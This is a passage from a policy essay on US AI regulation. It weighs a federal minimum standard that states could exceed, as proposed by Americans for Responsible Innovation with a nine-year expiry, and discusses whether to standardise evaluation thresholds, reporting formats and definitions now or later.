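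Critics also fear that a uniform rule would be weak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. They want a federal minimum that states can exceed. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) details such a plan, under which a developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy equivalent or less demanding state rules, but states could still set stricter ones. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

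A minimum of this kind addresses the fear of weak rules well, but it duplicates some work in states that ask for more. It does less to prevent bad measures, because a poor test can also become entrenched as a minimum. The expiry date helps, but nine years is a long time in this field. Nine years before ARI published its plan, researchers had only just introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A regulator would have to replace its tests far more often than Congress reconsidered the law.

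The case for waiting to standardise is strong for thresholds, which are much harder to change than reporting formats because companies' legal duties depend on them. It is weak for reporting formats, because a common format for listing the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards in place during a test is easy to change and leaves institutes free to use different methods. The case is weakest for definitions, since an institute can explain what it means by "risk" or "baseline" without waiting for better science.
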